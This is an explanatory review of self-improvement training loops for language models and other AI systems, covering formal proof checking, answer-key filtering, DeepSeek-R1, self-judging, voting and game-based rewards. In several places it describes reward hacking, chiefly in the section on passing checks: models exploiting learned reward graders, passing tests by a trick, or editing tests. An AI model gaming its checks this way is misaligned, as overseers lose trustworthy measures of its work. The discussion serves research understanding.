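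Informal reasoning now seems to lead in finding new proofs, and Lean often checks them afterwards. But none of these results compares the two approaches on the same problems with equal computation, and AlphaProof's published tests cover only competition problems. The two approaches may also be less separate than they look. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI hasn't named the model or published its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much formal proof contributed to its training. Models that reason in ordinary language can train on problems with known answers or on another model's judgments, but neither check is as strict as Lean's kernel.

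### What Lean doesn't check

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement means what its writer intended. A Lean disproof of the faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture would be correct but reveal nothing about the real one. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. If a problem mistakenly assumes that a number is both less than 2 and greater than 3, a program can "solve" it without doing the mathematics the problem was meant to test.

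Such mistakes occur even in statements that people have translated carefully. Hubert and colleagues found false statements and contradictory assumptions in miniF2F and corrected them before testing AlphaProof. Polu and colleagues solved two problems adapted from the IMO, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the Lean version of one is much weaker than the original.

A wrong translation does little harm in training, where AlphaProof only needs problems to practice on, but it matters when someone relies on the result. The equivalence test that helped train DeepMind's translator doesn't solve this problem, because it requires a correct translation to compare with. Someone still has to check the translation by reading the formal statement and the definitions it uses. Much of Lean's appeal is that this is usually far easier than checking a long proof.

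The Navier–Stokes result had a different mismatch. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but the written argument, which mathematicians are trying to learn from, hasn't been formally checked.

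Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving. It returns the same result for a valid proof of 2 + 2 = 4 as for a valid proof of the hardest Olympiad problem. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes, in discussing the October release, that a formal proof does not establish that a result is new or important. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

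In a competition, someone has already chosen problems worth solving. AlphaProof's matchmaker rates how "interesting" a problem is based only on how often AlphaProof has tried and solved it. This is a sensible way to choose what the program can learn from next, but a poor guide to what mathematicians want to know. Hubert and colleagues describe mathematical taste as an open research question.

### A checker that is itself approximate

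Chemists plan how to make a molecule by working backwards. They look for simpler molecules that would react to form it, then plan how to make each of those. As in a proof that splits into several goals, every part needs its own solution. Several research groups have trained synthesis planners on the results of their own searches, following expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero. But chemistry has no equivalent of a proof checker, and the final test of a reaction is to try it in a laboratory, which is slow and expensive.

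*SureRoute* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ChemHarness, a substitute checker developed at the company XtalPi that applies chemical rules and looks for similar reactions in the literature. In one example, the target molecule contains both an acid group and an ether. Most of the models tested proposed forming the ether last, by a standard reaction at another site on the molecule. The atoms balance, but ChemHarness flags a conflict because the acid group would react first and produce a different compound.

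On XtalPi's own set of 350 industrial molecules, the company's chemists found flaws of this kind in 19 to 27 per cent of the first suggestions from three general language models. When ChemHarness reordered each model's suggestions, the rate fell to between 0 and 0.9 per cent. But the lower rate counts only flaws that ChemHarness can detect, so it would leave out any problem its rules don't cover.

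Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a self-improving loop is only as trustworthy as the checker that selects its training data. When a chemist rejects a route that ChemHarness approved, XtalPi uses the case to correct the rules. Without such corrections, a planner trained on approved routes would learn to repeat the mistakes that the rules let through, and more search would help it find those mistakes.

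## Language models trained on answers that can be checked

Lean checks every step of a proof. No program can do that for reasoning in ordinary language, but a program can often check the result, by comparing a final number with an answer key or running a piece of code on a set of tests. Since 2022, researchers have used such checks to build a loop much like expert iteration. A language model makes many attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning before it answers. A program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer, without checking the reasoning that led there. The model then trains on those attempts, and the improved model tries again.

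### Keeping the attempts that succeed

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe an early version, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which they say was inspired by expert iteration. They started with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, and showed it ten questions with worked explanations. One of their tasks was CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life. For each of 9,741 training questions, the model wrote an explanation and picked an answer. A program then discarded the explanations that led to wrong answers.

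By a rough estimate, this filter keeps many explanations that reached the right answer by luck. Before training, GPT-J answered 36.6 per cent of a separate set of questions correctly. At that rate, the first round would keep about 3,565 explanations for the model to train on. A random guess is right one time in five. If the model could reliably answer some questions and guessed at random on the rest, about 2,020 of those explanations would come from questions it could answer and about 1,540, or more than two-fifths, from lucky guesses. The filter still helps, because it raises the share of explanations that don't depend on guessing from 21 per cent to 57 per cent.

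Repeating the loop raised accuracy to 68.8 per cent. The model learned nothing from questions it got wrong, so Zelikman and colleagues gave it the correct answers to those questions as hints, asked it to explain each answer, and trained it on the explanations with the hints removed. Accuracy rose to 72.5 per cent, about the same as that of a version of GPT-3 roughly 30 times larger. Training GPT-J to answer without explanations gave 60.0 per cent.

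Luck matters much less when adding long numbers, because a guess is almost never right. Without hints, the model generally learned to add numbers of one length only after it had mastered the length below, much as the model in the 2018 amplification experiment learned short sequences of shuffles before long ones. More random sampling produced more right answers, including more reached by wrong reasoning. After training on those, the model's written working in arithmetic became meaningless and it stopped improving. The loop also needs a model that already does better than chance. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, couldn't begin to improve this way even in arithmetic.

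In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried the loop on larger models and harder problems, and called their version ReST-EM. In each round, a PaLM 2 model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems. The group kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate, and retrained the original model on them.

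ReST-EM has no tree search. The expert is just the model with a filter on its output, and the group writes its policy as

q(y|x) ∝ r(x,y) p(y|x).

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the model writes solution y to problem x, and r is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. Filtering therefore removes the wrong solutions and leaves the relative odds of the right ones unchanged. If the model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, 32 attempts have an 81 per cent chance of including at least one correct solution. If it solves the problem 0.1 per cent of the time, the chance is 3 per cent. Filtering is a policy improvement operator, but all its information about which solutions are better comes from the checker.

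The largest model gained about six percentage points in mathematics and reached 41.9 per cent after three rounds. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3 per cent, so feeding the improved model back into the loop helped a little. In a second experiment, on about 2,300 introductory programming problems, nearly all the gain came in the first round. Further rounds made the model worse on new problems while it kept improving on the training problems. Singh and colleagues suspect it was overfitting to a small set of problems. This is less of a problem in Go, because each game of self-play produces new positions.

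The group also compared training on the model's own solutions with training on human ones, using one solution to each of about 5,000 problems. The model's solutions worked better. The group suggests that they are easier to learn from because they are closer to what the model would naturally write.

### DeepSeek-R1 and long reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek replaced the separate rounds with continuous reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first trained a model called R1-Zero. This stage started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained to predict text, and used no human examples of reasoning. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for keeping the reasoning in a marked section before the answer. A program checked each answer against the known result or, for code, by running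 tests.

For each question, the model made 16 attempts with rewards r₁ to r₁₆. Each attempt then received an *advantage*, which measures how well it did compared with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If four of the 16 are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87, so rare successes have a large effect. If all 16 get the same score, the question provides no signal. STaR and ReST-EM discard wrong attempts, but this method also trains on them.

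Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its responses also grew much longer. It increasingly checked its work, went back to earlier steps and tried other approaches, although the reward didn't require any of this.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls, R1-Zero started from a base model already trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek found that some of the web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. In early trials, the same kind of training produced no meaningful gains on AIME with two much smaller models. Guo and colleagues conclude that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the model it starts from.

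R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek trained its main model, R1, in several stages that added readable examples and rewards for helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same AIME problems.

DeepSeek then used about 800,000 samples from R1 to train smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, while a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0 per cent. As in Hex, copying a strong teacher was easier than learning from results alone. But R1 was a much larger model, so this experiment doesn't show how far a model can get by copying an amplified version of itself.

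### Why tree search did not work for DeepSeek

DeepSeek had also tried to copy AlphaZero more directly. Its language model divided answers into marked reasoning steps, and MCTS searched over these steps, guided by a value model. DeepSeek then trained both the language model and the value model on the solutions the search found, and repeated the process.

Guo and colleagues report two main obstacles. The first is that a reasoning step can be almost any passage of text, so there are far more possible next steps than in a board game. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try at each point, but this could leave it stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The second is the value model, which guides every step of the search by judging whether an unfinished solution is going well. DeepSeek couldn't train it well enough for the loop to keep improving.

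An unfinished argument may be harder to judge than a Go position partly because a mistake in it doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. The model might notice the mistake later and correct it, so the argument's value depends on how good the model is at finding its own errors. AlphaProof's tree search has an easier task in this respect, because Lean rejects invalid steps.

DeepSeek also tried rewarding each reasoning step separately, but found it hard to define a step, to tell whether a step was correct, and to stop the model from exploiting the network that graded the steps.

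Guo and colleagues caution that their failures don't prove these methods can't work. MCTS did improve answers when they used it with a value model trained in advance, but the model didn't keep getting better from its own searches. Other researchers are still working on the problem. *DeepSearch* (2025), for example, adds MCTS to training with checkable answers.

R1-Zero does a kind of search without a tree. It can try an approach, find a contradiction and start again within one long piece of text. The model itself determines when to backtrack, and the only outside judgment comes at the end.

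### Problems that the model sets itself

All these systems need people to supply the problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement by having one model both set and solve the problems. Each problem is based on a program, an input and the output the program produces from that input. The solver is given part of this and must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.

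The model sets a problem of the first kind by writing a program and an input. A Python interpreter runs the program on that input to confirm that it works and to generate the correct answer. The interpreter later checks the solver's answer. Nobody has to write an answer key, and the answer can't be wrong because it is defined as the program's output.

The model also has to set problems of a useful difficulty. It makes several attempts at each new problem, and if it solves a share s of them, the reward for setting the problem is

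1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

With eight attempts, a problem solved once earns a reward of 0.875, one solved four times earns 0.5, and one never solved earns nothing. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the most to problems the solver can barely solve. It can also reward luck, since a long calculation that ends in yes or no would earn about 0.5 even if the solver could only guess. The reward is therefore a much less exact measure of a good problem than the check is of a correct answer.

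Training on these programming puzzles also improved the models' performance in mathematics. Two seven-billion-parameter models gained an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points there. On a combined average for mathematics and coding, the best model scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models that also started from a pre-trained language model but trained on human-written problems. "Zero data" means that people supplied no training problems, but the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, including code.

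*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) uses "self-improvement" for any such loop that runs without continuous human supervision, even if it relies on outside verifiers. Under this definition, a self-improving model may rely entirely on a program such as a Python interpreter to determine which answers are correct.

Extending the idea beyond code is harder. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WIST*, warn that models that invent all their own tasks can drift and get worse over repeated rounds. Their system retrieves web pages on a chosen subject. The model writes questions and answers while it can see a page, then tries to answer the questions without it. Training this way raised the average score of one four-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematical and general tests from 33.3 to 43.1, compared with 40.6 for a method without outside documents and 41.8 for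 one with a fixed collection of documents.

The web pages bring in outside information, but the check is less strict than running a program. The checker compares the solver's answer with the one the model wrote when it could see the page. If the page is wrong, or the model misread it, training rewards the solver for repeating the error.

### The claim that reasoning models repeat AlphaGo Zero

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) proposes a loop for language models based on AlphaGo Zero. A model such as GPT-4o first amplifies its ability by reasoning at length before it answers. A new model then learns to give the same final answers without that reasoning. The new model can itself reason at length to reach better answers, which are used to train the next model. Ord calls this a plausible route to rapid improvement and a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI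 systems improve their own abilities.

The same loop is central to *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In the scenario, the loop first works on tasks with clear answers, such as mathematics and coding, then extends to other tasks once models can judge less clear-cut work. This extension is an assumption about future models, not evidence that the loop will work on those tasks.

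R1-Zero resembles AlphaGo Zero in some ways but differs from Ord's proposal in what it learns:

| | AlphaGo Zero | R1-Zero | Ord's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random network | Model trained on text | Model trained on text |
| Amplification | Tree search | Long written reasoning | Long written reasoning |
| Training target | The search's visit counts and the winner | Attempts with high rewards, including the reasoning | Final answers without the reasoning |
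| Intended result | Better moves from a single evaluation | Better reasoning | Better answers without reasoning |
| Outside check | Rules of the game | Answer keys and tests | Answer keys and tests, where they exist |

Each word that a model writes takes a separate run of its network, so long reasoning fits the definition of amplification. R1-Zero's training is a weaker match for distillation. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to do in one step what previously took a search, whereas R1-Zero learns to use many steps well, and it used more of them as training went on. In terms of Go, this is closer to improving the search procedure than to compressing its results into the network. R1's rise on AIME is therefore good evidence for training with a reliable checker, but little evidence about whether the fast model in Ord's loop would keep improving.

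Some reasoning may also be impossible to compress into an immediate answer. A person can memorise that 17 × 24 is 408, but has to work out the product of two new 20-digit numbers step by step. A network does a limited amount of computation before it writes its first word, so it may need the intermediate steps however long it trains. Ord recognises a version of this problem and suggests that each new model might need many more parameters. AlphaGo Zero's network learned only part of what its search could find, even though the output of a Go search is much simpler than an argument.

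Ord lists further reasons for doubt. The gains might level off quickly, each round might take too long, or the loop might need too many rounds. It might also work only in areas such as mathematics and coding.

The number of rounds could be a serious obstacle. Ord estimates that AlphaGo Zero needed 1,960 rounds, based on 4.9 million games at 25,000 a round. That division gives 196, and the 4.9 million games come from the three-day training run. The 40-day run, which produced the ratings he cites, used 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. If each round took a language model one day, 1,160 rounds would take more than three years. But language models start with far more knowledge than a randomly initialized Go network, so they might need fewer rounds.

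### New ability or more reliable answers

A model that solves more problems after training may have learned something new, or it may give its best answers more often. Researchers try to distinguish these cases with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has ten problems, and the untrained model solves each of them 5 per cent of the time. After training, it solves eight of them 90 per cent of the time and the other two never. With one attempt per problem, its score rises from 5 to 72 per cent. With 100 attempts per problem, the untrained model scores 99 per cent and the trained model 80. Training has made the model far more useful, but the model can no longer solve two of the problems.

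Yue and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models they tested did better when k was small, but their base models overtook them when k was large. They concluded that the training mostly made the models more likely to use reasoning they were already capable of, whereas learning from a stronger model could add new ways of reasoning.

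One would expect this if training can reinforce only what the model samples. A solution that the model finds once in a thousand attempts has less than a 2 per cent chance of appearing in 16 attempts. Training on other problems changes the same network and may make that solution even rarer. The noise in AlphaGo Zero's search guards against a similar risk.

Singh and colleagues found no crossover in the earlier ReST-EM results. The trained model did better at every k they tested, although its lead was usually largest at k = 1. They also warned that the training may not raise the score for a single attempt as high as the score for many. R1 still had such a gap, solving 79.8 per cent of the AIME problems on a single attempt but 90.0 per cent when any of 64 attempts could count.

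The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models in their study may not have trained for long enough. Researchers at NVIDIA made this case in *ProRL* (2025), which describes a much longer training run on a wider range of tasks. Their model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. This is evidence that the base model doesn't set a fixed limit on what training can achieve, but the base model might have solved those problems with more attempts.

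That caveat points to a difficulty with the question, because a language model usually gives every possible text some probability, however small, and so could in principle write any proof by chance. Suppose a proof depends on 100 choices and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If training raises the success rate for each choice to 99 per cent, the model completes the proof 37 per cent of the time. Training has only made each choice more reliable, but the model can now write a proof that was previously out of reach in practice.

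In the same sense, a random Go player has some tiny chance of playing a perfect game, yet AlphaGo Zero still learned something new. The proofs of long-standing open problems that OpenAI's models produced in 2026 make it hard to argue that current methods can only repeat familiar solutions. It is unclear how much training on checkable answers contributed to these proofs, because OpenAI hasn't published comparable attempts by the base models.

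A more useful measure is how much computation a model needs to solve a problem before and after training. Yue and colleagues identify a real risk that training narrows the range of solutions a model tries. This narrowing could stop the loop unless each round brings new problems within reach before the model loses the variety it needs to solve them.

### When passing the check is not success

In Go, a program that finds a surprising way to win under the rules has still won. In most other tasks, the check is a proxy for what the task requires. Suppose a problem asks for a program that recognises prime numbers, and the tests use 2, 3, 4, 9 and 11. A program that accepts only 2, 3 and 11 passes all five tests but wrongly rejects 5. A correct program gets the same test results, so training will make both programs more likely.

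More tests would catch this trick, but any finite set leaves some inputs untested. A model that can edit files or see how the scoring works might also change the tests or look up the expected output. Stronger amplification can make this problem worse. If one attempt in 10,000 finds a loophole, a model that makes 10,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of finding it at least once, and training can then teach the trick to the next model.

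Answer keys are harder to exploit in this way, but they don't check the reasoning. Lucky guesses got through STaR's filter on multiple-choice questions. When Singh and colleagues gave a model the correct answer as a hint, as STaR had done, they found substantially more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. A model can improve its score while learning bad explanations, which matters if people later rely on those explanations or give the model problems where the same reasoning fails.

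Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward R1-Zero on reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit learned reward networks during large-scale training. They also found it safe to have a language model compare an answer with a known correct one, as long as the answer was short and well defined.

Writing tasks and open-ended questions have no reference answer to check against. For these, DeepSeek used networks trained to predict which responses people would prefer, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. Longer training against those networks could lead the model to exploit them. DeepSeek relied on examples for much of the rest of the training on these tasks. Guo and colleagues consider large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks an open problem.

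The limit of 400 steps contrasts with AlphaGo Zero, which kept improving for 40 days with its games scored by rules that stayed reliable throughout. With a learned reward, more training can become a risk because the model gets better at finding the reward's mistakes.

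## Language models that judge their own answers

Stories and advice have no answer key, and no simulator can show whether they are good. A separate network can score the responses instead, as DeepSeek's did for R1, but it is cheaper to let the model judge its own work. The model writes several answers, keeps the ones it rates highest, and trains on them. This version of the loop is the least like Go, because the model's own ratings may be its only measure of success.

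The method can work only if the model judges answers better than it produces them. For many tasks, such as sudoku, checking an answer is easier than producing one, but researchers have to measure whether a language model has this advantage on a particular task.

### What a judge can add

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30 per cent of the time. A judge marks each answer right or wrong, and a program picks at random from those marked right. If p is the chance that an answer is right and a is the chance that the judge marks it correctly, the chosen answer is right with probability

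pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

A judge that is right 60 per cent of the time raises the success rate from 30 to 39 per cent, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time raises it to 79 per cent. Once the judge has accepted at least one answer, writing more doesn't help, because a judge that marks answers only right or wrong can't rank the ones it accepts. If the model learns to reproduce the chosen answers perfectly, the next round starts from the new rate:

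| Judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60 per cent of the time | 30% | 39% | 49% | 59% |
| Right 90 per cent of the time | 30% | 79% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Shares the writer's error | 30% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.06% |

In the last row, the same misconception affects both writing and judging, so the judge accepts 90 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones. As a result, the right answer becomes rarer with each round.

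A model that judges its own answers may be reliable on some questions and, on others, repeat the errors it made when writing the answers. If the 90 per cent judge handles 80 questions out of 100 and the misconceived judge handles the other 20, the average success rate rises from 30 to 64 per cent in one round and then approaches 80. Meanwhile, the model is losing its ability to answer the other 20 questions, which the average does not show.

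*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this advantage. Let J(f) be the average quality of model f's answers, and let f[w] be the same model after a judge has reweighted its answers, for instance by discarding those the judge marks wrong. The *generation-verification gap* is J(f[w]) − J(f). In the first round of the example, the gap is 9 percentage points for the weaker judge, 49 for the stronger one, and −25 for the judge that shares the error.

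According to Song and colleagues, a model improves only if its answers vary in quality, the judge's scores track that quality, and training closely reproduces the filtered answers. If training loses at most ε in quality, the model improves by at least the gap minus ε. The Hex group had identified nearly the same limits on improvement, except that here the expert's advantage over the model comes entirely from the judge.

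Song and colleagues measured the gap by having models write 128 answers to each of several thousand mathematics questions and then judge those answers. They used the answer key only to score the results. The smallest models solved some of the problems but had essentially no gap. Larger models had a gap when they wrote a justification before giving a score. Labelling answers correct or incorrect was less reliable. With some methods of judging, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with the computation used to train the model.

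Most models had no gap on factual recall questions, presumably because a model that can't recall a fact can't recognise it either. When the group repeated the loop, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds and the answers became less varied. Larger models didn't take longer to reach this point. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, still gained a lot from search when its training ended.

### Sharpening

A model that trains only on its own output can't gain new information. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain how it can still improve through what they call *sharpening*. The model may already contain good answers that it seldom produces when generating text in its usual way, and training can make them easier to produce.

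Suppose a model begins its response with "yes" 60 per cent of the time and "no" 40 per cent. After "yes" it has many possible continuations, the most likely of which has a probability of 0.3. After "no" it gives the same argument 90 per cent of the time. A program that always takes the most probable next step starts with "yes" and produces a response with a total probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The most probable response that starts with "no" has a total probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A program can find it by sampling several complete responses and comparing their total probabilities.

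More generally, sharpening trains a model to produce the response with the highest *self-reward*, a score computed from the model alone. The simplest self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response. This is easy to compute for any one response, but finding the response that maximises it is intractable in the worst case.

Huang, Block and colleagues tested this with seven models on six tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses often gave better results than taking the most likely next word each time. Training on the chosen responses also helped, though they tried this with only some of the models and tasks. The method depends on *coverage*, meaning that the original model must be reasonably likely to produce good responses, so that they appear among the samples. In theory, a version that deliberately explores unlikely responses can avoid this requirement.

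Sharpening resembles distillation in Go because a slow search over responses produces the training data for a faster policy. However, a Go search also applies the rules of the game. The search over responses uses only the model's probabilities, so it can select a common misconception if the model assigns it a high probability.

Self-judging can therefore help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. It can also make the model give its best existing answers more consistently, as sharpening does, or make it drift towards whatever the judge rates highly. The judge's scores rise in all three cases, so they can't show which one has happened.

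### Scores and votes

The most direct substitute for a win in a game is a grade that the model gives its own answer. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding language models (2024) grade their own responses and train on the results. Later researchers have mostly treated the judge as this method's weak point, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's biases, such as a preference for long or neatly formatted text.

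A model's approval of its own changes can also be nearly meaningless. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model tested its own drafts and judged whether to adopt them, though the changes were to its instructions rather than its network parameters.

GPT-4o adopted 243 of its 252 drafts, and in one run it was still making changes after 101 rounds. Stroganov then had each model compare its answers under the old and new prompts without knowing which was which. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places. GPT-4o had no consistent preference in any of its 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 preferred the old prompt's answers in eight comparisons and the new prompt's in three, with seven undecided. Claude Opus 4.5, which always stopped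 within a few rounds when told to improve itself, preferred the new prompt's answers in seven of ten. The samples are small, and because each model judged its own answers, the test could miss a consistent bias.

In majority voting, the model answers a question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one, so no grades are needed. R-Zero (2025), which also invents its own problems, uses this method. R-Zero was the method without outside documents that Li and colleagues compared with WIST. In those tests, it raised the average score of an eight-billion-parameter model from 42.1 to 45.5.

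A vote works if the right answer is the model's most common one. If the right answer appears 40 per cent of the time and the wrong answers are scattered, a vote over many samples will nearly always select it. If it appears 30 per cent of the time and one particular mistake appears 45 per cent of the time, the vote will usually select the mistake, and training will make that mistake more common. If a model gave the same answer to every question, every vote would be unanimous, much as with the "universal answer" in the discussion of HCH. Voting also helps little with stories, because two good stories hardly ever match.

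Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Gains* that even tracking how often the vote is correct can fail to reveal trouble. They trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, in three separate runs, with majority votes as the reward. The votes were about 77 per cent correct in the first round. In one run, the votes later improved from 77.9 to 85.1 per cent correct and became more unanimous. Meanwhile, the share of the model's test answers that ran into the length limit rose from 47 to 96 per cent, as its output degenerated into endless repetition. The other two runs ended the same way.

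### Hints that change the answer

In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a training signal that also works for advice and creative writing. One model, the Proposer, writes a question and a hint. A second, the Generator, answers the question with and without the hint. Training then makes the Generator favour the answer it gave with the hint, even when no hint is present.

The Proposer's reward measures how much the hint changes the Generator's view of its original answer. If that answer consists of T tokens (words or parts of words) a₁ to a_T, the reward is

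δ = (1/T) Σₜ [log π(aₜ | question) − log π(aₜ | question, hint)],

where each probability also depends on the earlier tokens. If the hint lowers a typical token's probability from 0.50 to 0.40, δ is about 0.22. The Proposer loses reward for long hints and repeated questions. The Generator trains only on pairs in the lower half of the δ range, because a very high δ may mean that the hint gave the answer away. In the pairs kept for training, δ averaged about 0.05, so the hint made each token of the original answer roughly 5 per cent less likely.

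After two rounds of G-Zero, the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base on seven measures of chat, instruction following and mathematics rose from 33.95 to 35.43. A Llama model's average rose from 42.77 to 43.90. R-Zero improved the Qwen model's scores more on both mathematics competition tests, but the model's score on the strictest measure of instruction following fell from 43.1 to 37.6 per cent. G-Zero did not lower any score by that much.

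Over 70 per cent of the training pairs involved advice, writing or other non-technical requests, yet mathematics scores also improved. Huang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to better-structured reasoning. The explanation may be simpler, since Song and colleagues warn that further training can raise a score just by teaching a model to format its answers as expected. The training used no outside judge, but an outside large language model graded the chat results in the evaluation.

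The larger weakness is the assumption that a hint improves the answer. A false hint can change an answer as much as a true one, and δ measures only the size of the change. The paper proves a performance guarantee for a simplified version of the method, but the guarantee weakens as the hinted answer is worse in more pairs.

### Summaries as a guessing game

Another approach turns an open-ended task into a game with a known answer. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes SpyRL, which is based on a party game about finding a spy. Five copies of a model summarise a document. Four see all of it, and the other, the spy, sees a version with a fifth of the text hidden. The players then read all five summaries and vote on which one came from the spy.

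The program assigned the spy, so it can check each vote exactly and reward correct ones. Writers lose reward when others suspect them. Let m be the number of votes a player receives and m̄ the average among the four fully informed players. With both of the method's weights set to 1, the spy's reward is −(m − m̄). Each other player gets a quarter of what the spy loses, minus (m − m̄) for that player.

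Suppose the spy gets three votes and one informed player gets two. Then m̄ is 0.5 and the spy's reward is −2.5. The suspected informed player gets 0.625 − 1.5 = −0.875, and the other three get 0.625 + 0.5 = 1.125 each. The rewards add up to zero, so a writer gains only by attracting less suspicion than the others.

Training with SpyRL raised a four-billion-parameter model's score for summarizing government reports from 30.2 to 36.7, measured by overlap with reference summaries. In a separate creative writing experiment, ten doctoral students ranked stories without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained model's stories to the original's in 80 per cent of comparisons on one set of prompts and 85 per cent on another. This is stronger evidence than a language model's grades, because the human raters took no part in the training. SpyRL also roughly matched a model trained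 with GPT-4o as its judge.

Despite the paper's term "self-verifiable rewards", the program can verify only the spy's identity. The writers' rewards depend on the votes, which are still the model's judgements about text. Wang and colleagues found that summaries and stories with more votes tended to rank lower when GPT-4o judged their quality, but this correlation could weaken with more training. A writer might avoid suspicion by packing in minor details from the full document, which would make the summary more complete but not better.

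The choice of game also matters. A version trained on mathematics got worse at summarising and at creative writing, where it won 40.9 per cent of comparisons with the original model.

### Training the judge

Researchers can also train a model to judge answers better. A verifier trained with an answer key can learn to tell whether a solution is wrong, but not where the argument fails. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) addresses this with a second model, trained on human feedback, that grades the verifier's criticisms.

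In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) get the criticisms from the model itself. A model that can't find the mistake in a solution can often find it when given a correct solution for comparison. They use the model with access to the correct solution as the teacher, and train the same model to give similar criticisms without that access. At test time, a generator writes a solution, the trained verifier criticises it, and the generator tries again, for up to 20 rounds.

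They tested this on mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than a fifth of the time. The loop's accuracy was 20.6 per cent with the untrained model as verifier and 27.4 per cent with the trained verifier. A model four times as large reached 17.8 per cent in a single attempt. On science questions that Qwen3-8B had failed in every initial attempt, the success rate was 1.5 per cent without a verifier, 2.1 per cent with an untrained one and 21.0 per cent with a trained one. The scores given by the untrained verifier kept rising from round to round while accuracy stalled.

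Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator inside this loop, with a reward for a correct final answer. Its success rate on the first attempt, before any criticism, rose from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent. The same number of extra steps of ordinary training with checked answers gave no improvement. The gain looks real, but it relied on outside information throughout, since the verifier learned from correct solutions and the generator's reward came from an answer key. The experiments don't show whether the trained verifier would help with advice or fiction, where no such solutions exist.

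### Auditing the gains

Even with an answer key, luck is easy to mistake for improvement. Xu and colleagues measured this by testing an unchanged model twice. Qwen3-8B failed 25 competition problems in all 128 attempts the first time, but solved seven of them at least once the second time. All seven would have counted as gains under a common measure of new ability.

A single test can make a problem look impossible when it is only very hard for the model. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 53 per cent chance of failing all 128 attempts in one test, and a 47 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

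To get a better baseline, Xu and colleagues combined 11 evaluations of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts at each of 60 problems. They then compared several kinds of training on the same stream of practice problems:

| Source of the training signal | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Rarely solved problems improved, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (three runs) | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
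| Model's own solutions, checked with an answer key | +1.8 | 2 |
| Solutions from a larger model (three runs) | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

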